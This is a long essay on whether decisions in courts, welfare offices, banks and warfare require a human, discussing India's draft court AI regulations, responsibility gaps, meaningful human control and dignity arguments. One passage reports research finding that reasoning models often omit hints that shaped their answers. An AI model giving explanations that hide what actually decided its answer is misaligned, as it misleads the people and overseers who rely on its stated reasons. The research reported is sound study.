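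In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court trusted judges to give a risk score no more than its proper weight. The Indian draft regulations do not rely on judges to do this, and ban risk scores outright. But they treat an AI-written judgment or a suggested sentence much as Wisconsin treats a score, as advice that must not be the sole basis for the decision. (Outlook India reports that AI could not recommend sentences, but regulation 20 seems to allow it.) This difference in treatment is hard to justify, because if a single number can sway a judge too much, a fluent judgment with reasons and precedents could probably sway her more.

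Chandrachud objects to deciding a person's liberty by a probability score because a bail decision must consider the individual, the allegations and the evidence. But a judge who refuses bail because the accused might flee is also making a prediction, possibly a less accurate one. If so, banning scores would keep some people in jail who could safely go home. A better defence of the ban is that the accused can dispute a judge's statement that he has no fixed address, but not a secret formula. That defence would not cover a simple, published score whose every input he could check.

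### A presumption in favour of AI

Regulation 16 requires every court to look for AI tools that demonstrably improve access to justice, reduce delays or make administration more efficient. It creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, and anyone who restricts a tool or refuses to permit it must record reasons. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R want the committee to drop the regulation. They object that it reverses the usual burden for a risky technology, because a cautious officer must justify refusing a tool before anyone has shown that it is necessary.

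They also read regulation 16 as obliging officers to use AI, which seems to overstate what it requires. A judge who does her own research has not refused to permit anything, and regulation 40 lets the officer who supervises a system reject any of its outputs. Still, a junior judge with 2,200 cases may not feel free to ignore a tool her High Court has approved to reduce delays.

The committee has a strong reason to want those tools. Chandrachud cited about 56.4 million pending cases and roughly 15 judges per million people, compared with the 50 that India's Law Commission recommended in 1987. He thinks "the best use of AI in a court is the boring one", such as transcribing, translating and finding defects in new filings, because this work takes up time that judges should spend on deciding. This is the best argument for letting AI assist judges at all, but it depends on how courts use the time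 saved, since a judge who is simply given more cases will have no more time to check a precedent.

Judges could also lose the ability to check AI's work. In the Essel judgment, the Supreme Court warned that AI is "an alternative to our own thinking" (quoted in Mint's *Supreme Court quashes Essel insolvency order*) and that lawyers and judges may come to depend on it. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R worry that if AI takes over legal research, junior lawyers will lose the work that teaches them to recognise subtly wrong arguments. They cite a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 44% of responding judges used tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% had received any training or information about AI.

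They also criticize the draft for calling for explanations "where appropriate" without giving parties a right to them, and for leaving human dignity out of its principles. Chandrachud wants litigants to have a way to challenge AI errors, including mistranslations, and wants independent audits instead of the draft's in-house ones.

The regulations are not yet in force. Chief Justice Surya Kant described them as a draft in a speech in Samarkand on 1 October 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026), and on 28 November Chandrachud was still suggesting changes before the committee finalised them. After that, the Chief Justice of each High Court will choose when they take effect in that court and the courts below it, so litigants in one state may get these protections well before those in another.

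### What sets a court apart

Chandrachud argued that judges should be human because a judgment is an exercise of public power by someone who has taken an oath, gives reasons and remains accountable through appeals. He said a language model "does not lose sleep over an innocent man in custody".

An oath did not prevent the misconduct in the Gummadi case, and its main practical value may be that a court can discipline a judge who breaks it. The possibility of appeal does not require a human at the first stage, since a litigant could appeal from a machine to a judge. Reasons matter more in court than in most other places because a higher court's reasons become law for later cases. An invented rule in a Supreme Court judgment could mislead every court in India, while an invented reason in a welfare file harms one family. The reasons must therefore be genuine, but this would not rule out a machine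 that could give genuine reasons.

Judicial independence is another reason for courts to keep judges human. Courts often decide disputes between citizens and the government, and the government might fund or host the system that decided them. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R fear that Indian courts will come to depend on private companies, some of them foreign, that answer to shareholders. With one update, a company could change how its system decides thousands of cases, whereas someone who wanted to influence thousands of judges would have to reach them one by one. This objection would hold even if the system had been more accurate than any judge when the court tested it. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R propose publicly owned systems, which would make courts less dependent on companies but would still let whoever controlled the system change thousands of decisions at once.

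Courts also correct other institutions' mistakes. If a bank or a welfare office uses a machine to make a decision, a human judge can review that decision. A similar machine in the judge's place might repeat any error. Keeping human judges therefore makes it safer to automate decisions elsewhere.

Neither argument clearly requires a human to decide every small claim at the first stage. Someone who has waited years to recover a modest debt might rather have a machine's decision this month, with a right to take it to a judge, than a human decision much later. The draft rules out such machine decisions for every court and every claim, whereas the EU's AI Act discourages them only in recital 61. For minor disputes, a right to reach an independent human judge quickly would probably preserve most of the value of human courts.

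### The welfare office and the bank

A welfare office also exercises public power, and it can take away a family's food. But its officials carry out government policy and are not independent of the government, and their decisions do not make law for anyone else. Courts can also correct their mistakes, which would make a human decision in the office less necessary if families could get to court. Chandrachud cited India's annual spending on legal aid as 6.46 rupees per person, which he said would not buy a cup of tea in most places. For many families who lose a ration card, the office is in practice the last place where anyone will look at their case, so someone there also needs to be able to correct mistakes.

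The draft regulations could give such a family a human decision, but only on appeal. Under India's food security law, people can complain to a district officer and then appeal to a State Food Commission. If that commission counts as performing "adjudicatory functions", which seems likely, the regulations would require a human to decide the appeal. They would not stop the welfare office from letting software cancel the card, and the family might go without grain until the commission heard the case.

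Parts of the draft would work well in a welfare office, such as the ban on unexplainable systems that affect people's rights. Making the official solely accountable would be less fair. A judge can usually adjourn a case to check a precedent, but an official with 96 seconds for each file cannot give herself more time. If she alone had to answer for a wrongful cancellation, the managers who set her workload would escape responsibility.

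Most of the reasons for requiring human judges do not apply to a bank. A bank does not make law or judge disputes between citizens and the state, and it generally owes nobody a loan. A customer can try another bank, though this will not help her much if all banks rely on the same score. She needs correct data, an explanation she can use and someone with the power to fix a mistake. A bank could provide all of these without having a loan officer decide every application.

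## Responsibility: the argument that someone must answer for the decision

If an official signs a cancellation that turns out to be wrong, the family at least knows whom to blame. India's draft court regulations make a judge solely accountable for what she decides with AI's help, and many people would demand a human decision elsewhere for the same reason. Their argument is roughly this:

1. For any serious decision, there must be someone whom others can blame, punish or call to account.
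2. Nobody can do this to a machine.
3. The people who built the machine or put it to use may have lacked the control or foresight that fair blame requires.
4. If a machine makes a serious decision, there may therefore be nobody to answer for it.
5. So a human must make the decision.

Philosophers call the situation in step 4 a responsibility gap: a machine has caused harm, and it would be unfair to hold any human responsible. Lawyers have a similar worry, because an AI system is not a legal person and no court can hold it liable. Corrêa and colleagues describe human oversight as a way to substitute a person for the system. They add that the AI Act does not itself set liability rules.

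### Machines that learn and weapons that choose

Matthias notes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we blame the manufacturer if a candle explodes, but we blame the user if he burns down his house with a normal candle. The user knows from the manufacturer's instructions what the product will do, which gives him control over it and makes him responsible. This no longer holds when a machine goes on learning after its sale. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. Nobody told the lift to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings.

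Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines and has to find new ways of dealing with the harm they cause; he does not conclude that a human must decide. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. He calls having an expert verify each diagnosis a "trivial solution", since nobody would need the machine if there were enough experts. This objection is convincing for a village without a pathologist, but less so for a welfare office, which has officials and wants to save their time.

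Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and a machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
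- The commander accepted a risk, as he would with artillery. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, he did not control the choice.
- Punishing the machine would require it to suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy. Such a machine would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to bear the blame. He holds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, both out of respect for the enemy and because grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He therefore concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

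Sparrow expects that requiring a human to approve each attack will avoid the problem only for a time. Combat is getting faster, and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, so armies will want weapons that don't wait for approval. He also describes a pilot who fires because an AI system has marked an aircraft as hostile, and asks whether we could still hold the pilot responsible if the marking was wrong.

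The pilot's case is a problem for step 5 of the argument. If it is unfair to blame a programmer for something she could neither foresee nor control, it is also unfair to blame a pilot or an official in the same position. A human decision closes the gap only if the person making it has enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame, and a rule requiring her signature doesn't give her either.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that Sparrow's gap exists in war. They point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight. Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children committed, because they armed the children and knew what would probably happen. In the same way, an army that sends out a nearly autonomous weapon remains responsible for what the weapon does.

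This reply also works for the welfare office. If tests have shown that 40 of every 1,000 cancellations are wrong, the office cannot claim it did not foresee mistakes, even though it could not have named the families. Matthias would object that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible for one. But a manager who knows the error rate and provides no quick way to correct mistakes has made a choice, and people can blame her for it. They can also blame her if nobody tested the system. A responsibility gap remains only where nobody could reasonably have expected that kind of harm, which is probably much rarer than Matthias and Sparrow suggest.

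### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons demanded "meaningful human control" over the use of force before anyone had defined it in detail. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it. They began with the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. On that theory, the process that leads to an action must be able to respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first test, and someone manipulated by another person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and adapt the two tests to it.

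Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond reliably to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. Testing this means asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. In their example, a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs succeeded only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. The ration-card system makes the same sort of mistake, because it tracks names rather than ownership and would flag the father whether or not he owned a lorry.

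Their *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Suppose the vendor's engineers know that the system confuses namesakes but assume the office will catch the errors, while the official knows she is responsible but believes the system is accurate. No one has both kinds of understanding, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say there is a responsibility gap.

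Neither condition requires a person to approve each act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view of some critics of autonomous weapons that a human operator must decide on every attack shortly before it happens, because people can control things from a distance and in advance. A commander who understands a weapon, and sends it only where it will behave as she intends, could be in control of an attack she did not individually approve. But they doubt that commanders today understand such weapons well enough, since a commander would have to judge, among other things, whether civilians were nearby, whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether her staff could switch the weapon off in time.

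Approval alone does not ensure control either, because an official can approve a decision without examining it. An office might gain more control by limiting the conditions under which the system operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot cope safely with cyclists. A welfare office could bar its system from using any vehicle record that lacks the owner's date of birth.

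The theory has two limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, so a system that meets both might still not be under meaningful human control. They also admit that a system under such control can do wrong, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon. A ration system that cancelled as many cards as it could might perfectly track a minister's wish to save money. People who agree on the two conditions can still disagree about the moral question of whether his reasons or the family's should count.

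### Paying for harm without blaming anyone

Under strict liability, the law can make someone pay for harm without proof that anyone was at fault. Simpson and Müller give the example of a company that sells a malaria drug knowing that it makes a few patients hallucinate. The company may owe those patients compensation even if it was right to sell the drug. A welfare office could likewise owe money to every family whose card it wrongly cancelled, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

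Strict liability can also give the office a financial reason to prevent mistakes. Suppose a system would wrongly cancel 40 cards, and an official could prevent 20 of these mistakes with 333 hours of checks. At an assumed wage of ₹300 an hour, the checks would cost about ₹100,000. If the office owed each family ₹10,000 for a mistake, the checks would save it ₹200,000. If it owed only ₹2,000, they would save ₹40,000, and the office would do better financially to let the mistakes happen. The incentive therefore depends on how much the office owes and whether families can claim it.

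Money would not undo a month of hunger, and the family would still not know why the office believed the father owned a lorry. But an institution can also explain its decisions if the law requires it to keep and disclose records. Only blame and punishment need a person who was at fault, and that person could be the manager who bought an untested system rather than the one who signed.

Liability rules that depend on whether a human took part can also make matters worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a human played a role. The directive would have given companies a reason to describe their products as having a "human in the loop" without explaining what that human did.

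### Harm for which nobody is to blame

People already accept some harm for which nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller imagine a bridge that collapses and kills people after the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years. Building a stronger bridge would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere, so the deaths are a tragedy but nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system ought to have its tolerance level. If a bridge fails in conditions it should have withstood, the engineer, the inspector or the driver of an overloaded lorry is to blame, but perhaps nobody is if the conditions were beyond that level.

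Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could be permissible even if they sometimes killed civilians, as long as civilians faced less risk than they would from an army of human soldiers and the risk was as low as technology allowed. Governments would have a duty to set and enforce this standard and would be to blame if they didn't, so people would still answer for the level of risk, though not for every death.

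Simpson and Müller also reject policies that raise the risk for some people in order to lower it for others, so a lower total is not enough for them. In the ration case, suppose that officials would wrongly cancel 60 cards, including 5 from families with very common names, and a system would wrongly cancel 40, including 30 from those families. The total would fall by a third, but the risk to those families would be six times as high. On Simpson and Müller's principle, the office should not switch to the system until it has removed this added risk.

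Sparrow would probably reply that a tolerance level does not give the dead man's relatives the answer they deserve. But a minister could tell them which risk she accepted and why, and that might be more honest than blaming a soldier who could not have prevented the death. Her explanation would satisfy them only if she had considered people like them when she accepted the risk.

### The moral crumple zone

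A human in the loop may be there mainly to take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. The title compares the human operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where many people blamed the operators even though the control panel had misled them about an open valve.

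The concept implies that requiring someone to answer for a decision can weaken accountability. If the law requires a person who can take the blame, an organisation can comply by hiring one. It then has less reason to fix the system, because each mistake looks like an official's carelessness. Wilson and colleagues quote the researcher Ben Green, who argues that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

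However, a person who answers for a machine's mistakes is not always a scapegoat. A surgeon who uses a robot has years of training, can inspect the equipment and can refuse to operate, so it is usually fair to hold her responsible for the operation. It would also be fair to hold an official responsible if she had 20 minutes for each file and her manager accepted her refusals.

### An official who signs 400 recommendations a day

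Suppose the welfare office gives one official 400 recommendations a day. In an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can check at most 24 files, or 6% of them. If 4% of the recommendations are wrong, there are 16 mistakes a day, and 24 files picked at random would include about one of them. She would sign the other 15 or so, and those families would lose their grain.

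She could not have known which 15, so it would be unfair to blame her as if she had knowingly signed a false cancellation. She might still be at fault for something earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who work with automated systems must check whether the system will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot neglects this check and then cannot avoid a collision, we can trace his responsibility back to that neglect. By the end of her first week, the official must have noticed that she could not read the files. If she said nothing, she deserves some blame. If she reported it and her manager kept the quota, most of the responsibility passes to the manager, who chose the number 400 and could have done the same arithmetic.

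People are to blame in this case, but not the junior official who signed the letter. For real accountability, a named senior official should answer for the quota, the score at which the system flags a household and the time it takes to correct a mistake. She would need to understand how the system confuses people with the same name, and have the power to stop it. The junior official could then spend her day on the 24 files where a mistake was most likely or would do most harm, and her signature on those would show that she had examined them.

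Checking all 400 properly would take 17 officials instead of one. There may be good reasons to hire them, such as saving families from hunger, and Indian law may in any case require an official to apply her mind to each cancellation. But the need for someone to answer for the decisions is not by itself a reason to hire them, because the senior official could answer for cancellations that nobody had individually approved.

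### Autonomous weapons

The responsibility argument should be strongest for weapons, because compensation cannot bring back the dead and war crimes are crimes committed by individuals. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that a human activates an autonomous weapon, which then selects a target and attacks without anyone's approval. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

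Criminal law makes it difficult to punish anyone for what an autonomous weapon does. A commander is responsible for a subordinate's crime only if she knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that commanders would escape liability in most cases, and that it would usually be unreasonable to punish a programmer who had not intended or even foreseen the act. Courts could still punish a commander who used a weapon she knew could not tell soldiers from civilians. The hard case is a well-tested weapon that bombs a surrendering unit for a reason nobody anticipated. Sparrow thinks the possibility of such deaths makes it wrong to use the weapon. Simpson and Müller think the bombing may be a permissible accident if human soldiers would have killed more people unjustly.

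Requiring an operator to approve each strike would give investigators someone to question, but the operator might know no more about the target than the official knows about the lorry. According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), journalists have reported that the Israeli army used two systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to help identify supposed targets in Gaza. Prompt Media points out that such tools are not necessarily autonomous weapons, since they support people who decide on attacks. A treaty banning only weapons that attack without human approval would therefore not cover a strike an operator had approved without thinking.

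The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve every attack. What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. This policy is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that people can exercise control in advance, but it meets their tracing condition only if someone who approves or uses the weapon understands it and expects to answer for it.

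No treaty is specifically about autonomous weapons. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with these elements. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and the member states decide by consensus. Early on 21 November, they agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should be binding.

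The UN holds that states and individuals remain responsible under international law, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This principle does not show that any particular commander had enough control to deserve punishment. A state can pay reparations for an unlawful attack even if no commander is guilty, much as a welfare office can compensate a family even if no official is guilty.

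The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The responsibility argument supports a ban on unpredictable weapons, because nobody can fairly answer for effects that nobody could understand in advance. It gives less support to a ban on every autonomous weapon that targets people, because a commander could understand a predictable one, choose when to use it and stand trial if she used it unlawfully. Someone who would still forbid it must think it wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill, even when a human will answer for the death.

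## Dignity, reasons and the claim to be judged by a person

Some people believe that a machine's decision can wrong a person even when it is correct and someone else will be accountable for it. To test this belief, we need a case in which the decision is correct but goes against the person, because if it were incorrect, the person's complaint might be about the mistake.

Suppose a family loses its ration card because households that own a lorry are ineligible for subsidised grain. The father appeals, but he did buy a lorry last year. In one version of the case, a careless human judge hears him. She reads messages while he talks, never opens the file, guesses correctly that he is lying, and signs a paragraph her clerk wrote beforehand.

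In the other version, a machine decides the appeal, and it makes fewer mistakes than human judges do. It takes the father's objections into account, checks the vehicle register and would have restored his card if the lorry had belonged to a namesake. It also gives him the true reasons for its decision. If he has a stronger complaint against this machine than against the careless judge, the complaint can't be about inaccuracy, the lack of a hearing or dishonest reasons.

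### Someone who can grasp what the decision means

One answer is that respect requires a decision-maker who can understand what losing the grain would mean for the family. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, argues that a legal opinion should reflect "authentic intellectual and emotional engagement with a case". An AI system has no felt, bodily experience, so it cannot understand the hardship a refusal may cause. Pasquale draws on the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, in which Justice Kiefel said that a minister who must consider people's representations has to "appreciate who is making them". A language model given a long description of the father could write as if it appreciated who he was, but Pasquale considers this a simulation.

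The careless judge could have imagined a month without grain, but she didn't try. If the ability to understand is enough, the father gained nothing from having a human judge. If she also had to use it, she wronged him too, and he has a claim to an attentive human. This second reading is more plausible, but it is hard to satisfy, since an official with 96 seconds for each file can't give each one enough attention.

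The accurate machine fails on both readings if it feels nothing. Greater skill with facts or law would not change this, so the argument would still apply to better machines unless they also developed feelings, which would be very hard to establish.

The American law professor Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubts that a human decision is generally more respectful than a machine's. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may rank someone in a few minutes, discuss their failings in public and take a dislike to them. Some users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. Huq suggests that people on welfare, who often face stigma, might likewise find a machine easier to deal with.

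This is a good objection where the outcome depends on a fact, such as who owns a lorry. It is weaker where the judge must weigh how a decision will affect someone, as when a court decides whether a parent may see a child. Pasquale also makes an exception for decisions that are both simple and minor, such as a fine for a driver filmed going through a red light, if the driver can soon appeal to a person nearby. He thinks such decisions are relatively rare.

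Huq also suspects that the wish for a human may be little more than an "aesthetic preference", and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary. He may be right about the children, but what counts as respectful often depends on custom. If people today feel that the state shows contempt by leaving their case to a machine, an office has a reason to take this into account. It could let each family choose, since some would prefer the machine.

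### Attention to the case beyond its category

Another argument is that each case deserves to be judged on its own merits. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice, which means judging a case without comparing it with earlier ones or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide it. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, likewise finds predictive algorithms incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice, because their authority comes from patterns in a population.

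Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith that shows what can be wrong with such patterns. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time, so its owner, who is out, believes that it is blue now. A friend who walks past looks at the screen and believes the same. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner was just unlucky, but something may be wrong with the friend's eyesight. Her belief depended on what was on the screen, whereas the owner would have believed the same thing whatever it showed.

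An office that cancelled a card because 90% of similar households own a vehicle would be in the owner's position. Checking the register, including the date of birth, is more like looking at the screen. Only the accurate machine made that check, so requiring evidence about this particular father favours the machine over the careless judge.

Huq accepts that general statistics are a poor basis for deciding what someone has done, because punishment based on them cannot deter. If a person will be punished for belonging to a suspicious group whatever he does, the threat gives him no reason to behave well. But Huq sees no obvious objection to using statistics for predictions, such as those behind bail and parole decisions. He adds that deterrence is the state's interest and not the individual's. This last point seems to overlook that someone punished because people like him are usually guilty has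 a grievance of his own, whether or not the state cares about deterrence.

Taken literally, the ban on generalising would rule out human judges too. An experienced official who finds the father's story believable relies on stories she has heard before. A more modest version would require the decision-maker to notice when a fact the category leaves out should matter. Suppose the father bought the lorry to drive his daughter to dialysis and earns nothing from it. A system built on a language model could extract this from his letter.

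Someone still has to decide whether the dialysis should count. If the law says that lorry owners are ineligible, neither a human nor a machine may make an exception, and Huq points out that new facts are then irrelevant. If the law allows exceptions, the decision is partly moral, and Huq would keep machines out of decisions with an ethical element. He bases this limit on what machine learning could do in 2020 or the foreseeable future. Language models now produce moral arguments readily, so anyone who wants to keep the limit needs a different basis for it, such as the view that nobody has given a machine the authority to settle moral questions for others.

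Better machines could meet the demand for attention to the facts of a case, but this would not automatically give them the authority to decide which new facts justify an exception.

### A judge who could be in the defendant's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expected the claim that humans catch machines' mistakes to "wear thin" as technology improved, so they looked for a defence of human judgment that did not depend on results. They propose role-reversibility, the principle that in a democracy, people who make decisions should themselves be exposed to decisions of the same kind. A juror who convicts a woman of theft could one day stand trial too, and knowing this should make her think, "There but for the grace of God go I." On their view, the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until robots also stand trial.

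The careless judge meets the condition of role-reversibility because she too could lose her income and need a ration card. She may never have thought about this, but the condition only requires that it could happen. The accurate machine does not meet it, and greater accuracy would not change that. Of the arguments for a human decision, this one depends least on how good machines are, but it also does least to protect the father from a bad judge, so role-reversibility can be at most one requirement among several.

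Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which a legal system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such end might be to stop judges from making harsh rules that they will never have to live under. A human judge exempt from the law would be dangerous because she could favour herself and her friends, but a machine with no interests of its own would have no motive to do so, though whoever controlled it might.

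If citizens are meant to govern themselves by judging one another, a machine cannot take their place, however well it behaves. But citizens could also govern themselves by making the rules the machine applies, provided the rules covered everyone, including the legislators. Whether this is enough depends on whether self-rule requires citizens to decide individual cases or only to control the system that decides them.

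The argument from role-reversibility also applies unevenly. It suits juries, whose members come from the public and return to it. It suits a loan officer, who may well apply for a mortgage, better than a welfare official with a secure salary, who is unlikely ever to need subsidised grain. The argument would therefore support human decisions more strongly in a bank than in a welfare office, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

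In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility facilitates mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Huq had already rejected mercy as a basis for a right to a human decision, because mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. But a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to have someone read his petition. If humans alone could grant mercy, a right to ask for it would be enough to require a human.

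Mercy of this kind matters most in sentencing, where a court expresses a moral judgment of the person in front of it. In the ration case, a machine could keep the family fed by following a rule that gave every family three more months of grain after a cancellation, even if that would perhaps not be mercy.

### Reasons that belong to the decision-maker

A decision-maker can also give reasons that are not her own. Nevada's employment department planned to use a Google AI service to draft rulings in disputes over unemployment benefits, according to press reports that Pasquale quotes. The system would analyse hearing transcripts and documents and recommend an outcome. The plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the ruling or revise it, and the department would investigate any disagreement.

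A referee who spends five minutes on a case can hardly read a hearing transcript. She also knows that only a disagreement will lead to an investigation. Experts in one of the reports warned that mistakes might be hard to correct, because a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If she signs without thinking, the claimant receives a page of reasons that nobody at the department has considered.

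In *Tickner v Chapman*, the minister relied on a summary of people's representations about land that First Nations women regarded as sacred. The judges held that assistants could help him find out what the representations said, but he had to evaluate them himself. This resembles the Indian requirement to apply one's mind. In another Australian case, there were 700 pages to read. Pasquale does not think a minister must read every page in such a case, but he thinks the minister should personally consider the main arguments. If there are too many cases for this, the law should let more people decide them.

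The careless judge fails this test, since her clerk wrote the reasons before the father had said anything. The accurate machine does better, because the facts it cites are those that determined its answer. We cannot tell which facts in the file made a difference just from knowing how a system produces text. This answers the objection Pasquale would make, that a language model only predicts the next word and so has no reasons at all. If the system would have restored the card had the lorry belonged to someone else, the father has learned something true that he can use in an appeal.

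The machine may lack any conviction that owning a lorry justifies taking away a family's grain. A father who wants someone to endorse the reasons and defend them to him wants more than a true explanation. An official could do this if they had studied the machine's decision, agreed with it and had the power to reverse it.

Huq objects that states often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He adds that people supplied the reasons for a machine's decisions earlier, when they chose its purpose and data. But the father wants to know why the system concluded that this lorry was his, and the designers' reasons explain only why it compares vehicle records. The courts' practice of dismissing some requests without explanation also does little to justify taking away a family's food without one.

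### Whether a machine's stated reasons are true

The thought experiment assumes that the accurate machine gives true reasons. Real language models can write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and readers naturally take this text as an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test whether the account is accurate by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, an accurate account should mention the hint.

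*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on two models from early 2025. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. These figures may not hold for newer models, but they show that a detailed explanation can leave out what decided the answer. Suppose a clerk had typed "seems dishonest" into the father's file. If this remark influenced the system and its letter mentioned only the lorry, he would have received false reasons, even though the decision was correct.

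Human reasons are also hard to verify. Huq compares other people's minds to black boxes and sees no stable difference in transparency between humans and machines. Machines are easier to test, though, because an office can run the same file again with one fact changed, whereas an official cannot forget what she has read. If the system cancelled the card in 100 out of 100 runs with the clerk's remark and in only 55 without it, the remark mattered, and the letter was misleading if it did not mention it.

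Such a test shows which facts affected the result, but not whether the system followed the legal argument it wrote down. It also depends on someone thinking of the right fact to change. An office that wanted to give families a language model's explanations would need to test them on the kind of cases it handles. Until they passed, it would have no good grounds for presenting them as the reasons for its decisions.

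### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine

Huq considers these arguments as part of a broader survey of what might justify a right to a human decision. He is concerned with American government agencies that make large numbers of similar decisions, such as those on welfare or bail. People design every such system and choose its data, so a right that any human involvement could satisfy would be worthless. He therefore takes the right to mean that a human must exercise judgment after the system has classified the person, and he sorts the possible justifications into four groups:

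- accuracy across the whole population;
- the interests of the person affected, who may want to take part in the decision and offer reasons;
- the quality of the state's own conduct, which should be reasoned and treat people as individuals;
- wider effects, such as those on the balance of power between the state and its citizens.

American law does not promise anyone a correct result. Criminal courts convict when guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt, which means accepting a few wrongful convictions. Huq reads the evidence as showing that machines usually make fewer mistakes than humans at tasks both can do. He cites Flint, Michigan, which had a very effective machine-learning system for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions and found far fewer defective pipes.

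A person may want to take part in a decision even if doing so does not change the result. Huq looks for this interest in the American right to a lawyer and finds that the law mainly protects a defendant's choice of who will speak for him. But he concedes in a footnote that he may have no complete answer to the view that the state's moral claim to obedience depends on citizens' personal participation, though he does not find that view compelling. His basic disagreement with the defenders of role-reversibility is over this view, and measuring error rates would not settle it.

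The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq answers that people the system had correctly refused, whom he calls the "Elizabeth Taylors", could also use a right to human review. Reviewers would believe some of them, and people with more money or education would probably appeal more often.

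Suppose, for example, that a system refuses benefits to 1,000 families and is wrong about 40 of them. Twenty of the wrongly refused families appeal, as do 80 of those rightly refused. The reviewer corrects 15 of the mistakes but also grants benefits to 16 families who are not entitled to them. If both kinds of error count equally, human review has made the results slightly worse, because the total has risen from 40 errors to 41 (25 wrongful refusals and 16 wrongful grants).

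But wrongly refusing a family is worse than wrongly paying one. If it does twice as much harm, the total harm falls from 80 to 66. Huq is right that wrongful payments do harm, because the money could have gone to someone in need, but hunger may well be more than twice as bad. He also assumes that reviewers have no easy way to tell honest appeals from dishonest ones. That is often true of a promise or an excuse, but a reviewer can check whether a father owns a lorry in a minute by comparing two dates of birth.

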